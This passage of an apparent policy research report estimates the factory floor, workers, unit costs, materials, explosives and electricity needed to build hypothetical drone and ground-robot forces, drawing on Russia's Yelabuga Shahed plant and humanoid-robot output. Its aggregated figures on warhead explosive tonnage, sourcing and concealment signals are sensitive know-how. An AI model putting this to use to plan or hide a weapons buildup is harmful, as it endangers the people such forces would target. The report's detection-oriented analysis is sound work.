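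A leaked plan supports the lower figure. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes documents from the state nuclear company Rosatom about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. The plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise Russia's output of Shahed-type drones by 78 per cent by 2029. The starting output would therefore be about 36,000 a year, which is within 6 per cent of the launch count.

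For the campaign force, the difference between strike drones and decoys affects the floor estimate more than any uncertainty about the size of the buildings. A force with Russia's mixture of the two would need about 107,000 square metres of core floor. If all 60,000 drones carried warheads, it would need about 186,000.

In April 2026 Russia launched 4,335 strike drones made at Yelabuga, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. That is a rate of 52,000 a year, or 0.44 per square metre per year if the core halls had not grown by then. By August, *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026) put production of two jet-powered models at about 3,000 a month. A month later, *В «Алабуге» строят подземные цеха для производства дронов* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reported that the underground workshops Russia was building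 at the site already covered about 42,000 square metres. Nobody has published output per square metre for the jet models, which may need more or less floor than the propeller models.

### Plans and achieved output

Yelabuga's contract with Iran called for 6,000 drones by September 2025, first built from Iranian kits and later with airframes made on site. Albright and colleagues estimate that it reached that total by the end of August 2024, about a year early. They calculated output by subtracting the drones Iran had supplied from the number Russia launched. Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia's Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023) deduced from serial numbers on wreckage that Russia had produced at least 420 drones between early July and late October 2023, or about 3.5 a day. The launch data suggest more than twice that rate for the year, which is consistent with the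 serial numbers giving only a minimum.

Russia's more recent plans have called for more drones than it launched. Its target for 2025 was 79,000 long-range drones, including about 34,000 decoys, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in Espreso (2025), but it launched 54,538. In January 2026, DroneXL (2026) reported a planned rise to 1,000 drones a day. Russia was then launching 166 a day, and by November 2026 it was launching 214. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* reports a plan for 60,000 long-range drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, and Levytska reports one for 11,000 drones in August alone. An estimate based on such targets would overstate how many drones factories produce per unit of floor area.

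Measured output per square metre has nevertheless risen fast. Yelabuga produced drones at a rate of about 4,700 a year in the first eight months of 2024, according to Albright and colleagues, though their monthly average implies closer to 5,300. The lower rate equals 0.06 drones a year per square metre of the two original halls. By late 2025, the core's output per square metre had grown fivefold counting only attack drones, and ninefold counting decoys as well.

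Counting the support buildings in use at each date gives about the same fivefold growth, from roughly 0.03 to 0.15. The rise therefore doesn't seem to come from moving component work into the building next door, which would make the assembly hall look more productive without any gain in efficiency. Russia seems to have filled half-empty halls with people and machines and obtained more parts from outside.

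Yelabuga, an ordinary factory using migrant labour and students, multiplied its output per unit of floor area within two years, so a measured density should not be treated as a physical limit on AI-run factories. Ukrainska Pravda reports that people there already work around the clock, which means robots could not raise output by working longer hours. Further improvement would have to come from faster processes, tighter packing or simpler designs.

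### Workers

Two early plans imply similar labour requirements. The documents that Faragasso and Albright studied list more than 1,100 people on a daytime shift, including designers and managers. The contract called for about 2,700 drones in 2024, or some 400 workers per thousand drones a year, and more if there was also a night shift. 112.ua's *Russia increases production of 'Shaheds' under international sanctions* cites an Associated Press report of a plan for 2,600 staff and 6,000 drones a year in 2025, or about 430 workers per thousand drones.

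No one outside the zone has an exact current headcount. Bermudez and colleagues estimate that the finished housing could hold about 20,000 workers, which would be 300 per thousand drones if all of them worked on drones and nobody commuted. All Eyes on Wagner's *Sanction Circumvention, Increased Production, Expanded and Militarised Facilities and More Foreign Labour* (2026) puts the housing capacity at 71,000, or more than 1,000 workers per thousand drones on the same assumptions. Housing is a poor measure of staff because the zone has many other businesses and the builders may be preparing for workers who have not come yet. Ukrainska Pravda, which reports that the zone created 25,000 jobs in 2025, considers a total headcount in the tens of thousands likely.

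A range of 300 to 430 seems most reasonable, which gives the campaign force 18,000 to 26,000 workers. If that range is right, Yelabuga grew mainly by hiring, and its floor density rose much more than its worker productivity.

In December 2022 the drone project had hired only 16 of the 479 people it needed, and managers complained that the shortage was disrupting the schedule. Faragasso and Albright explain that making the airframe takes a lot of labour, but that many of the steps are simple enough for beginners to learn quickly on the job. Such work is a natural candidate for automation, so the private-army argument is strongest here.

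Replacing Yelabuga's workers, however, would take 9,000 to 13,000 robots if each could do the work of two people on 12-hour shifts. That is several times the 2,000 ground robots in the capital force. A group that owned so many capable robots might have little reason to build drones with them, unless the robots were fixed machines that could do nothing else. Purpose-built machinery could greatly reduce the number, but it takes time to design and install.

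### From construction to steady output

Russia put up the shells of Yelabuga's buildings in three to thirteen months, but getting them into use took longer. The three support buildings with complete dates began operating 16, 20 and 21 months after construction started. The original halls were already standing when fitting out began in August 2022, and regular production still took another 13 months. During that time, Iran sent 600 disassembled drones to practise on and trained about 100 students from the zone's technical college to make airframes, help that few builders could expect.

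Output steadied in the summer of 2025, when launches levelled off. That was nearly two years after regular production started and almost three after fitting out began. Russia kept adding buildings during those years, so a plant of fixed size might have reached steady output sooner.

Each benchmark force must be built within twelve months, from start to finish. At Yelabuga, equipping two finished halls took longer than that, even with the backing of a state at war. A group that began with an empty building would have to work faster than Russia did to start production within the year, and would then need a much larger plant to finish in the months that remained. A company that already ran a factory for similar goods could start sooner. Better planning by AI might also shorten the delay, though the machinery would still have to be delivered and installed.

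### Small-drone plants

Small drones need far less floor. Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, plans a 15,000-square-foot plant in Fort Worth, Texas (Comoglio, 2026, *Wing To Invest Up To $125 Million In Fort Worth Drone Factory*). The plant would cover about 1,400 square metres, less than 4 per cent of one original Yelabuga hall, and have a capacity of tens of thousands of drones a year. If that means 20,000, the plant would make about 14 drones per square metre per year, about 25 times as many as Yelabuga's core. If it means 90,000, the plant would make about 65 per square metre.

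These are promises, and Yelabuga's figures describe drones that flew. A plant as small as Wing's probably also depends on other firms for most of its parts. But most of the gap has a simple physical cause. The number of drones inside a factory at any time equals its output rate multiplied by the time each one spends there:

drones in the building = drones finished per day × days each drone spends inside

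A Shahed-type drone is about 3.5 metres long and 2.5 metres across, and takes up nearly nine square metres. Yelabuga finishes about 180 drones a day, counting decoys. If each spent two weeks inside (an invented figure), the building would hold about 2,500. Parked side by side, they would cover some 22,000 square metres, nearly a fifth of the core floor, leaving the rest for benches, machines and aisles. The same floor could hold far more small quadcopters, which might take up a tenth of a square metre each and have no large airframe to mould and paint.

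Orqa, a Croatian maker of FPV equipment, claims much higher output. *Orqa Manufacturing Capacity Rises to 500K Products Annually at HQ* (sUAS News, 2026), a company press release, puts annual output at 290,000 "products", rising to 500,000 by the end of 2026. Not all of these are drones, because Orqa also sells video goggles and electronics. The release gives no floor area or headcount. Even if only one product in ten were a finished drone, Orqa would take about four months to make as many as the capital force needs.

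Output per square metre falls again for larger machines. In January 2025, the American weapons company Anduril announced its Arsenal-1 factory in Ohio, promising five million square feet, about 4,000 jobs and tens of thousands of systems a year. At 20,000 systems a year, the factory would produce 0.04 per square metre annually, well below Yelabuga's core. The low figure is partly explained by Anduril's range, which includes jet-powered combat aircraft and cruise missiles. A company planning decades ahead may also build more floor than it soon needs.

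| Plant and date | Product | Floor (m²) | Staff | Units a year | Per m² | Status and type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelabuga, January–August 2024 | Attack drones | 76,000 | Not published | 4,700 | 0.06 | Achieved; satellite measurement and launch counts |
| Yelabuga, late 2025 | Attack drones | 117,600 | Housing for about 20,000 | 38,000 | 0.32 | Achieved; satellite measurement and launch counts, including a few drones from Izhevsk |
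| Yelabuga, early 2026 | Attack drones and decoys | 117,600 | Housing for about 20,000 | 66,000 | 0.56 | Reported as achieved; satellite measurement and press reports |
| Yelabuga, contract rate for 2024 | Attack drones | 37,500 | 1,100 per day shift | 2,700 | 0.07 | Planned; leaked documents |
| Izhevsk, 2025 | Attack drones | Not published | Not published | 5,700 | Unknown | Planned; Ukrainian intelligence |
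| Orqa headquarters, July 2026 | Drones and other products | Not published | Not published | 290,000 | Unknown | Stated capacity; company statement |
| Wing, Fort Worth, November 2026 | Delivery drones | 1,400 | Not published | Tens of thousands | 14 or more | Announced capacity; press report |
| Anduril Arsenal-1, January 2025 | Drones, aircraft and missiles | 465,000 | 4,000 | Tens of thousands | 0.04 or more | Announced capacity; company statement |

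At Wing's lowest implied density, the raid force's 1,000 small drones would need 70 square metres of floor for a year, about the size of a flat. The capital force's 10,000 would need 700. These figures are based on one unbuilt plant for parcel-delivery drones, which carry no explosives. But even if the real density were ten times lower, the capital force's small drones would fit into 7,000 square metres, roughly a football pitch. Sceptics therefore can't use floor area to rule out a secret stock of small drones. The floor-area argument is much stronger for long-range drones, and the capital force also needs ground robots.

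### Dispersed workshops

Ukraine makes small drones without a single plant like Yelabuga. In early 2025 officials put FPV output at around 200,000 a month and the number of drone makers at about 500. Volunteers have also assembled FPV drones at home. At 14 drones per square metre per year, the national FPV output would need about 170,000 square metres, more than Yelabuga's core halls. Split equally among 500 makers, that is about 340 square metres each, the size of a small supermarket. The real firms vary greatly in size, and many make other kinds of drone.

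Dispersal leaves the total floor area about the same and may increase it, because each site needs its own tools, storage and aisles. It also makes output harder to estimate. An observer can estimate the output of a large hall from its floor area and its output per square metre. If the same work is spread across hundreds of rooms, measuring one of them reveals almost nothing about the total unless the observer also knows how many there are. A workshop may also do only one step, such as winding motors or soldering circuit boards, and so add to the force without producing any finished drones.

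Production of long-range drones is harder to split between sites, since the airframes are large and need moulds and drying chambers. Russia has concentrated this production. Its 2025 plan called for 5,700 attack drones from Izhevsk and 40,000 of the type made at Yelabuga, so Yelabuga was to make almost nine tenths of the total. The Izhevsk factory is also an example of a building with an ambiguous purpose. Its owner first announced it as a maker of equipment for nuclear power plants, according to Odessa Journal's summary of research by Matthew Bint and Fabian Hinz for the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

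Russia may have chosen one large site because it could protect it. Ukrainska Pravda verified 23 air defence positions around the zone and found records of only three Ukrainian drone strikes on it. Ukraine's own factories are within easy reach of Russian missiles, which is a strong reason to spread production out. Yet Ukraine appears to launch more long-range drones than Russia, so making drones in large numbers does not seem to require a single giant plant.

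If a group divided the campaign force's 107,000 square metres of core floor among 100 sites, each would have only about 1,100 square metres. At Yelabuga's ratios, the sites together would still need 60,000 engines and around 20,000 workers, or machines to replace the workers.

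## Unit costs, materials and electricity

Splitting production among many sites makes each building smaller, but the whole force still needs at least as much money, material and electricity. The total cost depends on the price of each machine, and published prices for similar drones can differ more than tenfold.

### Small drones

The Ukrainian company BlueBird sells an FPV drone with 10-inch propellers for 15,800 hryvnias, about $360, according to vctr.media. Drones of the same size cost around $5,000 in Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's programme for buying small attack drones. Part of the gap is profit. Western margins on military technology are 100 to 500 per cent, while Ukrainian margins are often below 100 per cent, according to the same article. Ukraine also checks its suppliers' prices by requiring manufacturers to submit an itemised breakdown of production costs, including what they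 paid for each component, to an authorised appraiser (LB.ua, 2026).

The origin of the parts matters too. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, found that some substitutes for Chinese components cost up to ten times as much. American buyers pay for such substitutes, and their prices still vary a good deal:

- The US Marine Corps paid $17 million for about 8,000 FPV drones, or roughly $2,125 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*.
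- The US Army's 2026 budget request, which Tollast cites, prices a bundle of six drones at $34,846. That is about $5,800 per drone, but the bundle includes a controller and goggles that an autonomous drone would not need.
- Drone Dominance planned to start at $5,000 and fall to $2,300 as orders grew, according to Lopez (2025), in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. By mid-2026 the target was about $3,000, according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

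Ukraine's average price per drone falls between these extremes. In 2024 its government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones worth 114 billion hryvnias, according to OSW's *Game of drones* (2025). That is about $1,700 each, though the average includes types much more expensive than an FPV.

A reasonable working figure is $1,500 per drone. $500 would buy a Ukrainian FPV and a small guidance computer, while the opening American price is close to $4,500.

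### Long-range one-way drones

The best-known cost figures for the Shahed come from files that hackers say they stole from a front company of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?*, Iran first asked Russia for $375,000 per drone, then accepted $193,000 each for 6,000. Before Russian production began, planners projected that a drone would cost about $48,800 once Russia made nearly everything itself. Another figure, $165,500, seems to also include the production line, licences and other investment. The War Zone could not confirm that the files are authentic.

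Other estimates are both lower and higher. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* cites an Israeli missile expert who put the cost at $20,000 to $30,000 and a British analyst who arrived at about $80,000 after inspecting the components of a captured drone. An estimate based on the parts of one early drone can't establish what a factory pays when it orders thousands. CSIS used $35,000 because Russia had since simplified the design; one drone shot down in October 2024, for example, had an engine with no starter or flywheel. Khomenko's *From $300K to $70K* reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of about $70,000.

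The price of the engine is a rough check on the low estimates. The head of a Ukrainian drone company told The War Zone that engines of this power rarely sell for less than $10,000, and a Chinese firm advertised a copy of the Shahed's engine for $13,580. At that price, the engine would account for just over a quarter of the cost of a $50,000 drone but two thirds of the cost of a $20,000 one, leaving little for the airframe, electronics and warhead. A factory ordering 60,000 engines would pay less than the advertised price, so $20,000 is possible for a stripped-down design but looks optimistic.

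American and Ukrainian equivalents cost about the same. The Pentagon prices its Shahed derivative, LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System), at $10,000 to $55,000, FlightGlobal reported in March 2026. The newsletter article *LUCAS* puts the first production contract at $30 million, enough for about 800 drones at $35,000 to $40,000 each. Ukraine's FP-1 costs $55,000, according to Scroll.media's *Ukraine Produces 3,000 Long-Range FP-1 Drones Monthly*. Since prices from makers in three countries fall in the same range, $50,000 is a fairly safe working figure for a propeller-driven drone. Jet-powered models probably cost more.

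### Ground robots

A tracked Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun defended a contested intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts the cost of such a vehicle at $10,000 to $30,000. That price excludes the remote operator and the drones that continuously watched the area and found the robot's targets.

Ukraine's bulk orders suggest a similar price. The defence ministry planned to contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026 and had already signed contracts worth 11 billion hryvnias, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry to contract 25,000 ground robotic systems in H1 2026*. That is about $10,000 per robot if those contracts covered all 25,000, and more if they covered fewer. But most of these robots carry supplies. Combat robots are the smallest group in the ministry's orders, according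 to its *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026).

Legged robots vary widely in price. Entry-level quadrupeds now sell for about $1,600, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese company Unitree launched a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall in 2024 at roughly $16,000, and its full-size model has sold for around $90,000. These prices are for unarmed machines, and nobody has shown that any of them can guard a street. A working figure of $20,000 fits the armed Ukrainian vehicles and a small humanoid, but it may be too low for a machine that can climb stairs, search a building and survive gunfire.

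| Machine | Published prices | Working figure | What the prices mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | $360 to $5,800 | $1,500 | Warhead, testing, losses in storage |
| Long-range one-way drone | $10,000 to $80,000, or $165,500 with overheads | $50,000 | Factory, launch equipment |
| Armed ground vehicle | $10,000 to $30,000 | $20,000 | Operator, drone support, repairs |
| Quadruped | From about $1,600 | Not used | Weapon, armour, load-carrying strength |
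| Humanoid | About $16,000 to $90,000 | $20,000 | Weapon, armour, software for combat |

### What the four forces would cost

| Force | At the working figures | If machines cost a third as much | If machines cost three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid force | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Capital force | $55 million | $18 million | $165 million |
| Campaign force | $3 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
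| Garrison force | $4 billion | $1.3 billion | $12 billion |

Ground robots account for $40 million of the capital force's $55 million cost. If a decoy costs a fifth as much as a strike drone, a campaign force with Russia's mix of the two would cost about $2 billion instead of $3 billion.

These totals cover the machines but not the factory. In the leaked Russian plan, overhead accounts for the difference between $48,800 and $165,500 per drone, or $700 million across 6,000 drones. Spread over 60,000 drones, the same overhead would add less than $12,000 to each and bring the campaign force to about $3.7 billion. Fixed costs make up a larger share of the total for a small force. Wing's planned factory in Fort Worth may cost up to $125 million, more than twice as much as all the machines in the capital force. A group that wanted only that force would save money by buying the machines or using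 a factory it already had.

Wages are a small part of the cost at Yelabuga. Faragasso and Albright report that foreign recruits earned 60,000 roubles a month, about $673 in 2024. At that rate, the 18,000 to 26,000 workers that the campaign force needs would cost $145 million to $210 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per drone. At $50,000 a year each, which is more typical of a rich country, the same workers would cost about $1 billion a year. Replacing workers with machines would therefore save far more money in a Western country than in Tatarstan.

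Few forces would be too expensive for a large company. The biggest American technology firms each spent more than $60 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, so the $4 billion garrison force would take less than 7 per cent of one firm's budget for these. The company would have more trouble getting the spending past its auditors and directors than finding the money.

A well-funded militia could afford the capital force but not the campaign force. US officials estimated in 2018 that Iran gave the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah about $700 million a year. The capital force would cost 8 per cent of one year's funding, while the campaign force would cost more than four years' funding. Such a group could still afford the capital force if the machines cost three times the working figure.

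Estonia, with 1.4 million people, planned to spend well over $2 billion on defence in 2026, so the campaign force would cost roughly its whole defence budget for the year. European countries with about ten million people, such as Portugal and Czechia, spend several billion dollars a year on defence. They could afford the campaign or the garrison force only by giving up most of their other defence spending for a year. Ukraine, which is at war, signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026, according to *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026), from its Ministry of Defence. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) converts the total to about $8 billion. At that pace, Ukraine commits the price of the campaign force to drones about every ten weeks.

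A threefold error in unit costs matters most for the two larger forces. If unit costs were a third of the working figure, the campaign force would cost $1 billion, which a rich militia could save in two years. If they were three times the working figure, it would cost $9 billion, more than many small states spend on defence.

### Materials

Few sources publish the weight of materials in each machine, so the totals below use assumed round figures. A small drone has one kilogram of battery, half a kilogram of frame, four motors and about a kilogram of explosive. A long-range drone has 60 kilograms of airframe. A ground robot weighs 100 kilograms, including 15 kilograms of battery and 60 kilograms of body, and has 20 motors. Armed tracked vehicles can weigh several times as much, which would raise the garrison totals in proportion.

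| Force | Batteries | Motors or engines | Magnets | Airframes and bodies | Chips | Explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | 1 tonne | 4,000 motors | Under 0.1 tonnes | 0.5 tonnes | Tens of thousands | 1 tonne |
| Capital | 40 tonnes | 80,000 motors | 5 tonnes | 125 tonnes | Hundreds of thousands | 10 tonnes, plus ammunition |
| Campaign | Under 100 tonnes | 60,000 engines | A few tonnes | 3,600 tonnes | Several million | 2,400 to 6,300 tonnes |
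| Garrison | 3,000 tonnes | 4 million motors | 400 tonnes | 12,000 tonnes | Tens of millions | Ammunition only |

The material for the raid force would fit in one lorry. The garrison force weighs about 20,000 tonnes, and an ordinary car plant produces that weight of vehicles in about three weeks. The garrison force's batteries would hold 500 megawatt-hours, about as much as those of 8,000 electric cars. Denain and Rivière put world battery output at 2 million megawatt-hours a year, so the force would need 0.025 per cent of a year's output. The campaign force's airframes contain about as much composite material as the blades of 80 large wind turbines.

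The world makes so many cameras, chips and bearings that even the garrison force would need only a tiny share of them. Precision gears for legged robots are an exception, because a humanoid needs dozens of them and few factories make them.

### Ordinary goods and restricted ones

Most of these inputs are goods that civilian firms routinely buy, but some are hard to obtain in certain countries. Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* found that Ukrainian drone makers increasingly produce their own frames, flight controllers, radios and cameras, but still depend on imported lithium salts, neodymium magnets, navigation chips and thermal sensors. China has a strong position in the supply of these imports. Tollast describes how it used that position to withhold batteries from the American drone maker Skydio in 2024, limit Ukraine's access to magnets and restrict exports of germanium, which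 thermal cameras need.

These restrictions have raised prices and slowed production but haven't stopped it. Snake Island Institute reports that Ukrainian firms paid three times as much for some components, yet the industry kept growing. An export ban also doesn't affect a builder inside the exporting country. If tripled parts prices tripled the cost of each machine, the capital force would still cost only $165 million.

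Most states control who may own weapons, as well as where they may be sent. The capital force's 2,000 ground robots need 2,000 machine guns, and the garrison force needs up to 200,000. At 500 rounds per gun, the garrison force would need up to 100 million rounds. Almost no state lets a company buy that many machine guns without asking what they are for.

### Explosives

Explosives are the only major input of an attack drone that a civil drone factory has no reason to buy. Delivery drones, crop sprayers and camera drones use the same motors and batteries as an FPV drone. Most states license the people who make, store or move explosives and require them to keep records. An unexplained purchase of explosives is therefore more significant to an investigator than even a large unexplained purchase of motors.

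The quantity of explosive differs greatly between the forces. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* lists Russian warheads weighing about 50 to 104 kilograms, which comes to 3,000 to 6,300 tonnes for 60,000 drones. Part of that weight is casing and metal fragments, and CSIS's earlier cost study lists only 40 kilograms of explosive for the basic drone, which lowers the minimum to 2,400 tonnes. If the same share of the drones were decoys as in Russia's force, the total would still be at least 1,400 tonnes.

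No private group has ever produced or bought military explosives in the thousands of tonnes, and states find it hard to expand their own supply. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986, and in November 2024 the US Army awarded a $435 million contract to build a single plant to restore production. A comparable plant would add about 15 per cent to the cost of the campaign force. It would also be a chemical works, which, unlike an electronics factory, needs large safety distances around it.

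According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024), the Yelabuga factory planned to receive a few thousand warheads from Iran before making its own. Faragasso and Albright write that the factory's managers lobbied for changes to Russian labour law so that people under 18 could work there, despite the toxic chemicals and the danger of explosions.

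But explosives constrain the small forces much less. The raid force needs about a tonne, and a raid the size of Spider's Web needs about a tenth of that. Armed groups have obtained such amounts before, as the IRA did for the bomb of about a tonne it used in its 1993 attack on Bishopsgate in London. The capital force's ten tonnes would be hard for a private group to obtain, but easy for plotters who control an army depot.

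The absence of explosives at a drone factory proves little about what the drones are for, because the warhead is a separate part and could be somewhere else. Finding explosives there, however, would be strong evidence of a weapons programme.

### Electricity

Life-cycle studies add up the energy used to make a product, from raw material to finished article. They cover car batteries, aircraft materials and consumer electronics far better than weapons, and their results often differ by a factor of three. Typical round values are 300 kilowatt-hours of energy for each kilowatt-hour of battery capacity, 80 for each kilogram of carbon-fibre composite, and 200 for roughly the amount of electronics in a smartphone. These figures include heat and fuel, so counting all of that energy as electricity overstates the load on the grid.

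With those values, making the parts and materials for a small drone takes about 0.3 megawatt-hours, mostly for the electronics. A long-range drone takes about 8 megawatt-hours, more than half of it for the airframe. This total is probably too high, because CSIS describes the original airframe as fibreglass lined with carbon fibre, and fibreglass takes less energy to make than carbon fibre. A ground robot takes about 6 megawatt-hours, mainly for its electronics and metal. Its battery accounts for less than 1 megawatt-hour.

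The builder's own factory uses much less. A car plant uses roughly one megawatt-hour of electricity per car. The same figure is a high estimate for each long-range drone or ground robot, since they weigh far less than a car. A small drone might need 20 kilowatt-hours for assembly and testing.

| Force | Used at the plant | Average plant load over a year | Embodied in bought parts | Average load of suppliers |
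|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | 0.02 GWh | 0.002 MW | 0.3 GWh | 0.03 MW |
| Capital | 2.2 GWh | 0.25 MW | 15 GWh | 1.7 MW |
| Campaign | 60 GWh | 7 MW | 480 GWh | 55 MW |
| Garrison | 200 GWh | 23 MW | 1,200 GWh | 140 MW |

A cruder method gives similar totals. The world generates about 0.28 kilowatt-hours of electricity per dollar of economic output. Multiplying that by the cost of the campaign force gives an average of 96 megawatts, compared with the table's 62 for the plant and suppliers together. For the garrison force, the cruder method gives 128 megawatts and the table gives 163. The agreement is partly luck, but it suggests the totals are unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of a few. If unit costs were three times as high, the cruder method would give nearly 400 megawatts for the garrison force.

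An ordinary car plant making 250,000 vehicles a year draws about 29 megawatts on average, more than any of the four builders would use on their own sites. Large AI data centres draw 100 megawatts or more, and the biggest draw about a gigawatt. A gigawatt data centre uses as much electricity in two and a half days as the campaign force's plant would in a year. If the group also ran its own large data centre, the drone factory would account for only a small share of its electricity use.

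A builder that made its own battery cells, composites and metals would use some of the electricity its suppliers would otherwise use. Even so, the campaign force's plant and suppliers would together draw less power than a large data centre. Electricity consumption is therefore poor evidence of a hidden force during production, but it may be better evidence once a garrison force is in use. If each robot drained and recharged a 2.5-kilowatt-hour battery twice a day, the garrison force would draw about 42 megawatts continuously, nearly twice as much as the plant that built it.

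### The dominant input in each force

The most important input for the raid force is explosives, because everything else it needs is cheap and has obvious civilian uses. For the capital force, it is ground robots, which make up nearly three quarters of the cost and most of the weight, and also need guns. The campaign force depends on engines and explosives. At the advertised Chinese price, its 60,000 engines would cost about $815 million, more than a quarter of the force's total cost. The explosives would cost much less but be far harder to obtain. The garrison force needs a supply of motors and gears, and someone willing to spend billions of dollars on robots.

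## Ground robots and automated factories: production models

Whether anyone could build 200,000 ground robots depends on how fast robot production can grow. Denain and Rivière imagined that robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, which would make demand almost unlimited, and asked how many the world could produce within three years. They first looked at current growth and at past emergency expansions of manufacturing, such as American fighter production in the Second World War. Then they worked out which factories, workers and components the expansion would need.

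| Machine | World output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Capital force compared with 2025 output | Garrison force compared with 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 12.5% | 12.5 times |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.5% | 2.5 times |
| Drones of all kinds | 16 million | 33 months | 0.06% | None needed |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable of the three, because it starts from a few hundred machines and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Few of these machines have done useful physical work, and IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that shows, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85 per cent of deployments.

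In the emergencies that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the factor by which output grew each year rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. For American fighters, for example, it rose from 1.25 before the war to 2.8. But even with wartime funding, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

### Production in late 2026

Output has grown quickly since the study appeared. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. At that pace, the garrison force would take about three years of world output instead of twelve and a half.

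Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100 worldwide, Counterpoint's estimate of 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports another Chinese industry body's claim of more than 40,000. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. For example, Unitree's cumulative total of about 18,000 excludes wheeled robots, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

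Nearly all of this production is in China. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that American companies such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025.

*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has installed most of a line in Fremont, California, designed to build a million Optimus humanoids a year. At full speed the line would build 20,000 a week, enough to supply the garrison force in ten weeks. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October that reaching that rate would take at least another year. In December he put large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale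 Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that Tesla left the entry for Optimus capacity blank in its quarterly report.

### Floor and workers for the garrison force

Denain and Rivière base their output density on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the American company Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will reach 60 per cent of that target, which gives about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, or roughly one per square metre. At that density, producing the garrison force would take 2.2 million square feet of factory space, or about 206,000 square metres. That is somewhat less than the production buildings of known size at Yelabuga.

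RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. At that density, the garrison force would need between 2.6 and 8.7 square kilometres of floor. But RoboFab is nearly empty, so its current density is a poor guide to that of a full factory, as Yelabuga's fivefold rise in density showed. Denain and Rivière also note that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year. A humanoid takes up much less room than a car, so 0.09 robots per square foot per year seems reasonable for a mature plant that buys its parts, and may be low.

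The number of workers is much less certain. Scaling the study's figures gives anything from 800 to 16,000, depending on the starting point:

- The study calculates that ten million humanoids a year would require 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building each plant takes about 2,000 people, or 40,000 in all. Battery factories employ about as many people to run them as to build them. On that ratio, 200,000 robots a year would need 800 staff.
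- Car plants need two to three times as many people to run as to build, which raises the figure to between 1,600 and 2,400.
- Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab. The same number per square foot would give the garrison force's plant about 16,000.

The two lower figures are indirect estimates of factory staff, based on the size of a construction crew. Tesla's Texas plant had more than 20,000 employees at the end of 2023, ten times the construction crew in the calculation. If each of the 20 plants employed that many people, the garrison force would need about 8,000 workers. RoboFab's ratio may be too high for a large plant, since a small plant has more managers and engineers per unit of output. A human-run plant therefore probably needs several thousand workers. Even 16,000 would be only 80 per thousand robots a year, far below Yelabuga's 300 to 430 per thousand drones, partly because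 Yelabuga makes its own airframes.

### Building the factory

Denain and Rivière think a Chinese builder with unlimited money could have a factory running in six to nine months, although ten to twelve is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though converting an existing car plant can take as little as six to ten months.

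A Chinese builder who spent nine of the benchmark's twelve months building the factory would have three months left to make 200,000 robots, and would need about 820,000 square metres of floor instead of 206,000. A Western builder starting from bare ground would still be building the factory when the year ended.

As at Yelabuga, construction can run well ahead of production. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) describes a second Optimus factory in Texas that went from a cleared site in late March to most of its steel frame by September. Tesla wants the plant to eventually make ten million robots a year, but the company has yet to get its first production line up to speed.

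### Gears

The scarcest robot parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. In the design that Denain and Rivière use, six are planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the hips, and four are cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year. If all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough of each type for 500,000 robots.

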